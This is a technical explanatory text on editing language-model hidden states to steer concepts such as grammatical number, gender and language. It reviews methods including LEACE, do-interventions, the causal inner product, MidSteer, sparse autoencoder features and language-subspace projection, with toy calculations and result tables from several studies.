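Guerner and colleagues tested the edit with the forced choice, requesting singular and plural verbs in sentences they had not used to estimate the direction. In GPT-2 large and Llama 2, the one-dimensional edit made the models prefer the requested form almost as often as the unedited models prefer the correct one. The same procedure failed for French gender.

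These success rates combine contexts that already call for the requested form with contexts that call for the other one, so some of the successes are easy. However, erasure alone left the models preferring the singular, so a high success rate for plural requests means that the borrowed concept parts overcame that preference.

The edit worked well even though the direction holds only half of the information about number. The forced choice depends only on which form is more probable, and a strong borrowed part can outweigh the clues to the old number in the rest of the state. Guerner and colleagues conclude that control doesn't require the exact causal direction, as long as the concept part holds a significant share of the information.

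Successful control is therefore weak evidence that the direction is right. In the invented data from the section on estimation, "go" is usually singular and "walk" usually plural, which tilts the mean difference δ towards the lemma. Someone could still use this tilted direction in a do-intervention to set the concept to singular in a "walk" text.

| Direction | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
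| Number axis | 86.5% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Mean difference δ | 21.0% | 4.3% | 68.4% | 6.4% |

Both edits pass the forced choice, because "walks" scores higher than "walk" in both rows. With δ, however, the model will most likely write "goes", because the borrowed concept parts contain some information about the lemma as well as the grammatical number.

### Adding a direction derived from the word vectors

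Another common edit adds the same vector to every hidden state:

h′ = h + αd.

Adding a vector d requires no projection, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the concept's current value. It is difficult, however, to find a d that changes one concept without changing the others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, derive d from the model's word vectors, without any labelled texts.

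They begin with pairs of words that differ in one property, such as "king" and "queen". Let γ be the average difference between the word vectors in such pairs, rescaled to a standard length. By the logit formula, adding αd changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by

α (e_queen − e_king) · d.

This product should be positive. For a pair that differs in another property, such as "King" and "king", the same product should be zero. Setting d equal to γ doesn't guarantee this, because the differences for gender and for capital letters may not be at right angles.

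Park and colleagues require this independence only for concepts that can vary freely, which they call causally separable. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The change from English to French and the change from English to Russian don't qualify, because a word can't undergo both. They then look for a way of measuring angles that puts causally separable concepts at right angles. They call it a causal inner product, and the version they use is

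⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ K⁻¹ b,

where K is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word in the vocabulary counted once. The matching edit is

h′ = h + α K⁻¹γ.

The skewed version of the four-word model from the first section shows what K⁻¹ does. In that version, the vectors of "walks" and "walk" differ along (0, 1), but a shift that changes only the number in the hidden state must be along (1, 1). K has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 5), and its inverse has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying the inverse by (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is the right shift. If we add three times this vector to the state for "The kids", the probability of "walks" becomes 93.5%. If we add three times (0, 1) instead, the probability of "goes" becomes 95%.

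The calculation works because the four-word vocabulary contains both forms of both verbs, so lemma and number are uncorrelated across its words. Park and colleagues make the same assumption about real vocabularies. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is about the list of words, not how often words occur together in texts. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained on texts could pick up that correlation, but the average difference between paired words would not.

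The assumption allows more than one inner product, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them. This is less of a problem for steering than it sounds, because for the concepts that define the inner product, a different choice changes only the length of d, not its direction, and the experimenter has to choose the steering strength anyway.

They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts.

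For the steering test, ChatGPT-4 wrote contexts in which the next word should be "king". Adding the gender vector raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" roughly unchanged. Adding the vector for capital letters raised the log odds of "King" and left those of "queen" roughly unchanged. The vector for French to Spanish didn't affect either pair much.

Park and colleagues also examined the most probable words after "Long live the". Without an edit, "king" came first. At α = 0.1 the top word was "Queen", and from 0.2 onwards it was "queen". At 0.4, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The edit therefore made the intended word the most probable in the whole vocabulary, which is a stricter test than making it more probable than "king".

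However, the same list shows that the edit changed more than gender. "Queen" ranked above "queen" at 0.1 and below it at 0.2, so the gender vector shifted the balance between capital and small letters at least slightly. "Woman" and "women" also rose into the top five, although they have no royal meaning. The theory guarantees only that the edit preserves the choice between words that differ in a causally separable concept, so any other word whose vector lies far along d can also rise.

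Lee and colleagues describe the main result as a link between three meanings of linear representation: words differ along a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. As evidence for their inner product, Park and colleagues report that most pairs of the 27 concepts are nearly at right angles. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds such right angles practically everywhere, even where they should not occur. The steering test is therefore more convincing evidence, but it covers only the final hidden state, and Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work.

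### Swapping values with an affine map

LEACE is an affine edit, meaning that it multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant. *MidSteer* extends it from removing concepts to exchanging them. The starting point is that erasure moves a state as far as the boundary between two values, so twice that movement should take it to the other side. For an orthogonal projection, this gives the reflection

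h′ = h − 2(v · h)v.

LEACE-Switch doubles the movement of LEACE in the same way. With the notation from the section on estimation, the edit for a two-valued concept is

h′ = h − 2 [u · (h − μ) / (u · δ)] δ.

LEACE-Switch changes the states least on average among all affine edits that reverse the covariance between the states and the concept labels. It changes the difference between the class means from δ to −δ. If the states have mean zero and identity covariance, LEACE-Switch is the same as the reflection.

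Reversing the difference between the two classes doesn't determine where they end up. In the earlier example, 80% of the texts are singular with a number coordinate of 1.5, and the rest are plural with −1.5. LEACE-Switch reflects each state around the overall mean, 0.9, which moves singular texts to 0.3 and plural texts to 3.3. The difference has changed from 3 to −3, as intended, but the model's boundary between "walks" and "walk" is still at zero. The model therefore rates "walks" as more likely than "walk" in every text. Estimating the edit from equal numbers of singular and plural texts would solve this, because the mean would then be zero.

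*Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that the smallest affine edit that changes only one of the two classes is a shift by the difference between the class means. To turn singular texts into plural ones, for example, one adds μ_plural − μ_singular to each singular state. The experimenter needs to know which texts are singular, but an unequal mix of the two classes doesn't distort the result.

The next table shows the methods' results on the same example when the requested verb is plural. Each percentage is the share of "walk" in the combined probability of "walk" and "walks".

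| Edit | Singular text, originally 1.5 | Plural text, originally −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep with α = 1 | −1.5 (95.3%) | −1.5 (95.3%) |
| Do-intervention | −1.5 (95.3%) | −1.5 (95.3%) |
| Adding −3v to every state | −1.5 (95.3%) | −4.5 (99.99%) |
| Mean shift for singular texts only | −1.5 (95.3%) | −1.5 (95.3%) |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.3 (35.4%) | 3.3 (0.1%) |

LEACE-Switch makes plural texts singular by design, since it exchanges the two values in both directions. The method called MidSteer is meant for requests that go only one way. Let a₁ be the covariance between the states and a label for the source concept, a₂ the same for the target concept, and u₁ = Σ⁻¹a₁. When Σ has an inverse and there is one source and one target, the formula simplifies to

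h′ = h + [u₁ · (h − μ) / (u₁ · a₁)] (a₂ − a₁).

The fraction measures how strongly the state expresses the source concept. The edit removes that amount of the source and adds the same amount of the target. Setting a₂ to zero gives LEACE. If every text belongs to either the source or the target, then a₂ = −a₁ and the formula becomes LEACE-Switch. MidSteer therefore has no advantage over LEACE-Switch on a data set that contains only singular and plural verbs, but the two differ when many examples belong to neither group.

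An experiment on the image generator SDXL illustrates the difference. All three methods were used to turn horses into motorcycles, and they did so about equally well when the prompt asked for a horse. When the prompt asked for a motorcycle, the unedited images scored 70.7 for how well they matched the word "motorcycle". The score fell to 52.9 with the reflection and 53.3 with LEACE-Switch but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

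The results for language are less clear. The aim was to replace toxicity with helpfulness in a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the scores at two strengths.

| Edit and strength | Toxicity (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 |
| Reflection, 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 |
| Reflection, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 |
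| LEACE-Switch, 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter, but no method made the outputs more helpful, so the effect looks more like suppressing one concept than exchanging it for another. The strengths are on different scales, because a complete switch corresponds to 1 for MidSteer and 2 for the other two methods. A fairer comparison is between MidSteer at 3 and LEACE-Switch at 5, which is two and a half times the LEACE-Switch setting for a complete switch. MidSteer still has lower toxicity there, at 0.309 compared with 0.346.

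Developers can build all these affine edits into the model's weights, so the edits add no overhead at run time. They can't do this with the do-intervention, because it averages probabilities after the softmax.

### Comparing edits with rewritten reviews

A forced choice shows whether an edit produces the requested word, but not whether the model reacts as it would if the text itself had been different. CEBaB, a restaurant-review benchmark by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), provides data for testing the latter. Annotators rewrote reviews to change one aspect, for instance turning a negative opinion of the food into a positive one. This expanded 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts, according to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022).

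The benchmark runs a sentiment classifier on an original review and on a version rewritten to express a new opinion. The change in the classifier's output is the true effect of the new opinion. Editing the hidden state of the original review should produce the same change. Guerner and colleagues compared removing the concept with INLP or LEACE against a do-intervention that used the same subspace.

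The table gives their results for classifiers that predict a rating from one to five stars. The direction loss ignores the size of the change. It is 0 when the predicted and true changes point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The total loss is the distance between the two changes, so it depends on both size and direction. RoBERTa is a model similar to BERT. The last column gives the best score among the methods in the original benchmark.

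| Model | Loss | INLP | INLP with do | LEACE | LEACE with do | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | direction | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| BERT | total | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | direction | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | total | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 | direction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 | total | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

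For BERT and RoBERTa, the do-intervention improved both losses with both subspaces, and the largest gains were in the direction loss with LEACE. Some improvement is expected, because removal doesn't set the concept to a chosen value and so makes the same prediction whether the annotator changed a negative opinion of the food to a positive one or deleted the opinion.

Guerner and colleagues' results are more mixed than they suggest when they write that the do-intervention improved only the direction for LEACE and only the size for INLP. In BERT, for example, the loss that compares only the sizes of the changes fell from 0.71 to 0.61 for LEACE with five classes. With two classes, positive and negative, BERT's total loss rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.37 for LEACE and from 0.52 to 0.55 for INLP.

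In GPT-2, a direction loss of 0.99 means that the edits gave almost no information about how the classifier would react to a rewritten review. For LEACE with the do-intervention, the total loss (0.68) is almost the same as the loss for size alone (0.67). This suggests that the edit barely changed the classifier's output, since a prediction of no change would make the two losses equal. One possible reason is that the benchmark's existing procedure uses the last hidden state of the review alone, without the prompts that Guerner and colleagues had to add in their other experiments.

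A low total loss can therefore be misleading. With two classes, LEACE with the do-intervention had a total loss of 0.28 on GPT-2, slightly lower than the best earlier method's 0.29. But its direction loss was again 0.99, so it did well on distance without predicting which way the classifier's output would move.

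## Whether the edits work across languages

In English, Guerner and colleagues could almost always get the verb form they wanted, singular or plural. They also tried the method on French, where an adjective has to match the gender of its noun. For example, after "une voiture" (a car, feminine), a model should give "française" a higher probability than "français". They again used LEACE to estimate a single direction, this time in a base-size French GPT-2.

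| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, English GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Adjective gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

In French, the gender direction holds 34% of the information about gender, and the rest of the state holds 43%. In English, the number direction holds more of the information about number than the rest of the state does. These shares don't translate directly into log odds, but they are consistent with the edit working in English and failing in French.

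Despite its high containment of 0.93, the French gender direction holds about as much information about the next word, other than the concept, as the English number direction does (0.14 against 0.13). This is because the French model's hidden states hold about twice as much of this information as those of GPT-2 large (2.02 against 1.02 on the same scale), and 7% of it lies in the gender direction, compared with 13% in the English number direction.

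Erasing the direction did not significantly lower the French model's accuracy, and the do-intervention scored lower than erasure. The two scores measure different things, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that the edit pushed the model the wrong way. The erasure score measures how often the model picks the form that the text calls for, while the do-intervention score measures how often it picks the form that the experimenter requested, in texts of both genders.

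We should expect a weak edit to score lower on the do-intervention than on erasure. Suppose an edit has no effect on a model that is right 90% of the time. Accuracy after "erasure" is still 90%. A request for the feminine succeeds only where the model already preferred the feminine, and a request for the masculine succeeds in all the other texts, so the two success rates average 50%.

### What else changed between the two tests

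Guerner and colleagues attribute the drop in French to the model. The best French GPT-2 they could find has fewer parameters than GPT-2 large and was trained on less data. In preliminary experiments, smaller English GPT-2 models also did notably worse than GPT-2 large on verb number, which supports their explanation because the language and the concept stayed the same. But they give no figures for the smaller models, so it is unclear whether size could account for the whole drop.

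Several other things differed as well.

| | English test | French test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | number | gender |
| Word to choose | verb | adjective |
| Models | GPT-2 large and Llama 2 7B | base-size French GPT-2 |
| Sentences | Wikipedia | three treebanks |

Any of these differences could matter, and so could two problems raised earlier. Most French nouns have a fixed gender, which may skew the estimated direction, and some pairs of words share their first token. If the model splits "française" into "français" and "e", for example, the edit can't affect the choice between the two forms.

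Two further experiments would narrow down the cause. The first would test number in French with the same model and treebanks, since French adjectives also agree with their nouns in number. The second would test English number and French gender in a single multilingual model, to hold the model constant. Guerner and colleagues report neither, so the failure they found, on one concept in one small model, doesn't show that the method fails for French or for gender in general.

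### Gender and number in Spanish

Spanish nouns, articles and adjectives agree in much the same way as French ones. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues studied gender and number in Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), using multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa and a small Spanish GPT-2. They compared each sentence with a rewritten version of itself, rather than comparing masculine texts with unrelated feminine ones. For example, they changed "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) to "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". Their program follows the grammatical links in the sentence, so it changes the article and adjective of "programador" but not the article of "código". A native speaker judged 73 of 100 sampled rewrites correct.

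The Spanish gender data set included only nouns for people and animals. A noun such as "puente" (bridge) is always masculine, so its gender can't be changed without replacing the word. The French data set had no such restriction.

The average change in the hidden state when a sentence is rewritten from feminine to masculine gives a direction that can replace the mean difference δ from the section on estimation. The two directions differ when masculine and feminine nouns occur in different kinds of sentences, because rewriting keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. In BERT's vectors for the nouns themselves, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.96 for number (an angle of about 16 degrees) and 0.80 for gender (about 37 degrees).

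This supports the suspicion that ordinary examples tilt a gender direction more than a number direction. But part of the gap may be chance, because the training and development parts of AnCora, the larger treebank, contained only 1,232 nouns for gender, 203 of them feminine, compared with 21,294 for number.

Amini and colleagues then used these directions to edit RoBERTa's hidden states. They masked an article, an adjective or the noun, then added the average change to the hidden state at the masked position or subtracted it. They wanted the resulting word probabilities to match those RoBERTa gives when the sentence itself is rewritten. They measured the remaining difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The values below are evidently rescaled, since this divergence can't exceed one bit, but they can still be compared with each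 other.

| Concept | Masked word | No edit | Mean difference | Average change from rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | article | 4.85 | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Gender | adjective | 2.29 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Gender | noun | 3.75 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| Number | article | 6.93 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| Number | adjective | 5.63 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Number | noun | 5.50 | 2.25 | 2.41 |

The gender edit from rewritten sentences closed 86% of the gap for articles and about 60% for adjectives and nouns. The corresponding number edit closed 70% and 56%. A linear edit can therefore work for gender in a language closely related to French. Rewriting the sentences improved the gender edit but not the number edit, as one would expect if δ is tilted mainly for gender. However, results varied a lot from sentence to sentence, so the small differences between the last two columns are weak evidence.

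The French test is only partly comparable. RoBERTa predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next word from only those before it. Amini and colleagues also didn't report how often the edited model preferred the requested form. Their measure covers the whole vocabulary, which makes it stricter in one way than a forced choice, but an edit could close most of the gap and still leave the wrong ending more probable.

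The small Spanish GPT-2 is closer to the French model. Amini and colleagues compared the hidden states of each noun before and after rewriting and looked for the directions along which the pairs differed most. In this GPT-2, the first one or two directions accounted for more than half of the variation, compared with about 20% for the first direction in BERT and RoBERTa. In all three models, a single direction separated most masculine nouns from feminine ones. So a small GPT-2 can represent gender in an orderly way, which is some evidence that size isn't the whole explanation. But a noun's ending often indicates its gender, and Amini and colleagues didn't edit this model's predictions.

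On ordinary text, their probes identified a noun's gender with over 90% accuracy from a vector that summarises the whole sentence. Accuracy fell to around 60% when the test set also included rewritten sentences. The probes had evidently relied on clues such as the topic, which made the result on ordinary text misleading. In "La mujer dio a luz a 6 bebés" (the woman gave birth to 6 babies), the verb phrase still suggests a woman after the program replaces "mujer" with "hombre" (man).

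When a noun in the text is changed from masculine to feminine, with no edit to the hidden state, RoBERTa becomes more likely to choose some form of "hermoso" (beautiful) and less likely to choose "racional" (rational). An edit that changed only the adjective's ending would therefore not reproduce how this model treats gender.

### Sparse autoencoder features

If a multilingual model uses one number direction for all its languages, an edit built for one of them could work in the others. To find out, researchers need directions that they can compare across languages. One source is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. For a state x, this gives

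x = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε,

where b is a constant vector, each vᵢ is a direction of length one, fᵢ says how strongly that direction is present, and ε is whatever the sum leaves out. Researchers call the directions features.

The network computes each fᵢ from x with a linear formula and sets negative results to zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises using many features at once, so most of the fᵢ are zero for any given word. Nobody labels the features in advance, so researchers look at the words that activate a feature and may find, for instance, that it responds to plural nouns.

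Unlike concept subspaces, features don't have to be at right angles to one another. Since fᵢ can't be negative, singular and plural may have separate features instead of lying at opposite ends of a single direction. Training can also split a concept among several features.

Editing works much as before. To set feature i to a chosen strength c, one computes

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)vᵢ.

This edit is the same as the overwriting edit, except that it computes the current value fᵢ with the autoencoder's formula instead of taking the dot product of the state with the direction.

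### How much of the grammar languages share

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained such autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English, while the developers of Aya aimed at 23 languages. Brinkmann and colleagues studied these 23 languages in both models, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. Their procedure for each language and each concept was as follows:

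1. Train a linear probe to recognise the concept, such as masculine gender, from sentences in that language.
2. Estimate how much each feature influences the probe's output.
3. Keep the 32 most influential features.

They then compared the sets of 32 across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features, was up to 50%. For two languages, this means that about 21 of the 32 features are the same. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The overlap was greater for concepts that occur in more languages, such as number. The two models gave similar results, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared features.

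The autoencoders may make the sharing look larger than it is. They learned their features from 250 million tokens of mostly English text, so they had little chance to learn features that occur only in, say, Turkish. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's internal states with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the model kept about 93% of its predictive performance on English and French, 85% on Turkish and 81% on Chinese, where 0% is its performance with the states replaced by zeros. The information lost in Turkish and Chinese could include grammar specific to those languages.

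They next removed features and applied the same probes again. Removing every feature that ranked among the top 32 in at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy in Llama 3 to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features that were influential in the most languages reduced accuracy to 64%. The probes therefore rely mainly on a small group of widely shared features.

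Brinkmann and colleagues selected the features for their influence on the probes, so some fall in probe accuracy was certain. That fall doesn't show whether Llama 3 itself relies on the features. They also noticed that some features that strongly affected a probe did not similarly affect the text the model wrote.

Features for different concepts also overlapped, by 13.9% on average, but those for singular number and masculine gender overlapped by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages mark the two together. The French pronoun "il", for instance, is both masculine and singular, and changing either gives a different word. This is another reason to expect more trouble with French gender than with English verb number. A gender direction estimated from French adjectives could easily include some information about number, because their endings mark both.

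### Changing translations with a single feature

A translation test by Brinkmann and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They wrote sentences in English, French, German and Turkish from templates partly adapted from CausalGym. They asked Llama 3 to translate between these languages and changed the tense, number or gender of the translation by editing one feature. They left out gender for Turkish, which has no grammatical gender.

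For each concept, they inspected the shared features and picked the easiest to interpret. They set it to a multiple of the highest value it reached in 20 million tokens of multilingual text, and tried several multiples to see which worked best. They edited only the last position at each step of the translation to avoid degenerate outputs such as endless repetition. Each combination of languages and concept had 64 examples.

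To score an edit, they fed the translations produced with and without it back into the unedited model and applied the probes. The edit counted as successful if the probe for the target concept gave different predictions for the two translations, and as selective if every other probe gave the same prediction for both.

Editing a single feature often changed the concept, but success depended on the concept and the language pair, and edits to some concepts often failed. Changes in other concepts were generally rare. So the same direction can affect grammar in several languages. The French experiment could not have shown this because it used a separate model. However, the search for shared features had already used all the languages in the test. A harder test would estimate a direction from English alone and use it to choose French verb forms.

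The scoring is also indirect. A probe's output can change because the edited translation uses different words, even if the grammar hasn't changed as intended. Edits are judged "selective" using only the concepts that had a probe, so a mistranslated noun would not count against an edit. Sentences from templates may also be unusually easy. Amini and colleagues found that the gender direction they estimated from Spanish templates differed considerably from the one they estimated from natural sentences.

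When Brinkmann and colleagues moved on to natural sentences from Flores-101, a collection of texts translated into 101 languages, some edits failed and others produced degenerate text. They had to tune the strength of the edit for each concept and each language. Values well beyond those in ordinary text often made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. They also cite *AxBench* (2025) by Wu, Arora and colleagues as evidence that autoencoder features are worse for precise steering than the difference of class means.

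The need for tuning doesn't by itself mean that languages use different directions. Suppose two languages share a number direction v at the final hidden state, and the rest of the state favours neither form. In the four-word example, "walks" and "walk" differ by 2 along v, so setting the state's coordinate along v to 1.5 gives log odds of 3, and "walks" gets 95.3% of the pair's probability. If the French forms "marche" and "marchent" differed by only 0.5 along v, the same setting would give log odds of 0.75, and "marche" would get 67.9%.

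Reaching 95.3% in French would require a coordinate of 6, which would also quadruple the number direction's contribution to the logit of every other word. A shared direction may therefore be usable in one language but cause too much damage in another. At a middle layer, the right strength also depends on how the later layers process the edit.

### Language itself as the concept

One can also treat the language of the text as the concept to edit. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Arithmetics* with neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to how active it is. Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons that are often active in one or two languages and rarely in the others. Related languages shared many of these neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish had 290 in common,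 about three quarters of each language's total.

They then asked the model six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a different language. They switched off the neurons for the question's language by setting them to zero or a small negative value. They also added each target-language neuron's average activation in that language to its current activation. They compared this method with replacing the activations with fixed values and with adding the difference between average activations. The table gives the best settings for Llama-3.1-8B.

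| Edit | Success when switching on the target only | Success when also switching off the source |
|---|---|---|
| Adding to neurons | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Adding the mean difference | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replacing activations | 32.8% | 43.0% |

Every edit worked better when it also removed the old language. For grammatical number, the do-intervention removes the old value automatically. The edits succeeded more often for languages such as German, Chinese and Japanese than for those that probably had little training text. Outputs were scored by a program that identifies languages, so an answer in the right language counted as a success even if it made no sense.

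Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off the neurons of one major language after another. The model then defaulted to the next most likely language, much as GPT-2 large defaulted to the singular after verb number was erased.

### Does removing language improve reasoning?

Language models usually solve maths problems better in English than in, say, Swahili. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language Is More*, tried to reduce this gap by editing a language subspace. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) describe and re-test the method in *Beyond Accuracy*. The edit weakens information about the language in the middle layers, where it may interfere with reasoning that all languages share, and strengthens it nearer the output, where the model needs it to answer in the right language.

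If the columns of U are directions at right angles, each of length one, that span the language subspace, the edit is

h′ = h − λUUᵀh.

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain projection. As a reference, Punglia and colleagues use λ = 0.3 in layers 10 to 19 of Qwen2.5-7B and λ = −0.3 in layers 20 to 27. They apply the edit only while the model processes the prompt.

To find the subspace, they ran the model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH data set in eleven languages. One method, which Zhao and colleagues also used, averages the hidden states for each language and takes the directions in which the averages differ. Eleven languages give at most ten such directions, which fits Guerner and colleagues' rule of one fewer direction than the number of values. The other compares the translations of each problem and takes the directions along which they differ most often.

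Neither subspace contains all of the difference that translation makes to a model's states. Punglia and colleagues tested both on MGSM, a set of 250 primary-school maths problems in the same eleven languages. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they looked at the intermediate layer where the subspace of averages did worst. At that layer, ten directions from the averages accounted for 24% to 45% of the change between translations, and ten from the second method accounted for 30% to 46%. In two of the models, the ten directions in which the states vary most, found without language labels, accounted for more of the change than the ten from the averages.

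### Language survives the projection

Punglia and colleagues then projected the subspaces out and tested whether probes could still identify the language. A probe trained on the original states often failed on the edited ones. When they removed the ten directions derived from the averages, its accuracy fell from 100% to between 24% and 36% in three models, where chance is about 9%, but stayed at 95% in the fourth, a version of DeepSeek-R1. A new probe trained on the edited states still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time at every layer and setting.

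The information about language was therefore still there. After removing features, Brinkmann and colleagues tested the edited states only with probes trained on the original states, so the drop to 61% doesn't show that the edited states had lost the grammatical information.

This doesn't contradict the theorem in *LEACE*, because removing the ten directions makes the language averages equal only on the MATH problems. Punglia and colleagues trained and tested the probes on MGSM, which has simpler problems and professional rather than machine translations. The language averages there probably differ in additional directions that the projection doesn't remove. Training a new probe on the edited MATH states would show how much of the failure comes from the change from MATH to MGSM.

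### Accuracy and the language of the answer

Finally, Punglia and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B solve the MGSM problems under 37 versions of the edit. The versions differed in how the subspace was found, the number of directions, the strength and the kind of projection. The researchers recorded whether each answer was correct, whether it was in the language of the problem, and whether it was both.

| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
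|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, reference strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit in the second row has the highest accuracy, an improvement of almost three points. However, nearly 12% of all answers with this edit were correct but in the wrong language, so a user who needs an answer in Bengali or Thai would be better off without it.

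Accuracy may have risen partly because a model that switches to English or Chinese is more likely to finish its answer within the 512-token limit. The same explanation usually takes fewer tokens in those languages than in Telugu or Bengali. Without an edit, 79% of Telugu answers and 37% of Bengali answers reached the limit. In 112 of the 407 combinations of edit and language, the share of answers that reached it changed by more than five percentage points.

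Only three of the 37 edits increased the number of answers that were both correct and in the right language. The edit with one direction did best, with an advantage of 1.6 points, or about 44 of the 2,750 answers. Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems on which they report its results, so they say it needs confirmation on new ones.

These results don't refute those of Zhao and colleagues, who reported that Qwen2.5 gained 0.94 points in accuracy and 4.69 in answering in the right language. They tuned the strengths separately for each language, whereas Punglia and colleagues used fixed procedures. In the published code, the tuning picks the edit with the best combined score for each language and never considers leaving the model unedited. If the gains are measured on the same problems used to pick the edit, they look larger than they are. Punglia and colleagues stress that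 they don't know whether this code produced the published figures.

### Changing the prompt instead of the hidden state

Punglia and colleagues suspected that the edits mainly push the model towards English or Chinese, so they tried to get the same effect without editing. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, the problem and a cue for the answer. They put the examples and the cue into English or Chinese and left the problem in its original language. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over the nine other languages.

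| Model | New prompt language | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | English | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 |
| Qwen2.5 | Chinese | +3.42 | −95.45 | −58.22 |
| GLM-Z1 | English | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 |
| GLM-Z1 | Chinese | −0.27 | −72.76 | −52.76 |

In Qwen2.5, changing the prompt raises accuracy about as much as the most accurate edit does, though the prompt runs had a higher token limit and a slightly different set of languages. The prompt change also makes the model far more likely than the edit does to answer in the wrong language. Since foreign-language examples can raise the score too, it is hard to credit the edit with separating language from reasoning. The similar gains don't prove that the edit and the prompt work the same way inside the model. The single-direction edit may be an exception, because it raised accuracy while almost all answers stayed in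 the right language.

When the problem was also in English, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 27 points. The model is much less accurate in the other languages, and neither the edits nor the English examples recover more than a small part of the difference.

For GLM-Z1, Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples but added a request to answer in the language of the problem. In one run, 72.5% of answers were both correct and in the right language, compared with 14.7% without the request and 70.4% with the original prompt. In a second run with a different random seed, the figures were 72.0% with the request and 73.8% with the original prompt. The request thus almost fully restored answers to the right language, but the English examples no longer gave a consistent gain over the original prompt.

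## What else the edits change

The logit formula implies that moving the hidden state along a concept direction can change the scores of not only the verbs the experimenter is watching but also adverbs, names and punctuation marks.

Suppose we add the adverb "quickly", with the vector (1, 1), to the four-word example. It leans towards the singular, unlike the earlier adverb "quietly", which leaned towards the plural. The text is again "The kids", and the edit raises the number coordinate from −1.5 to +1.5.

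| Word | Word vector | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.6% | 69.6% |
| walk | (2, −1) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 92.0% | 3.5% |
| goes | (−2, 1) | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| go | (−2, −1) | −0.5 | −3.5 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| quickly | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7% | 25.6% |

"Walks" is now 20 times as likely as "walk", so the edit passes the forced-choice test. But the model also writes "quickly" a quarter of the time, about 15 times as often as before. The edit adds 3 to the logits of both "walks" and "quickly", so the odds between them stay at 2.7 to 1. Before the edit, both were unlikely because "walk" had most of the probability. Even containment and stability scores don't show which word became more likely.

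Whether this counts as damage depends on what the model does after "The kid". If "The kid" produces the state (1, 1.5), the model also writes "quickly" a quarter of the time after it, so the edit has reproduced the model's normal behaviour for a singular subject.

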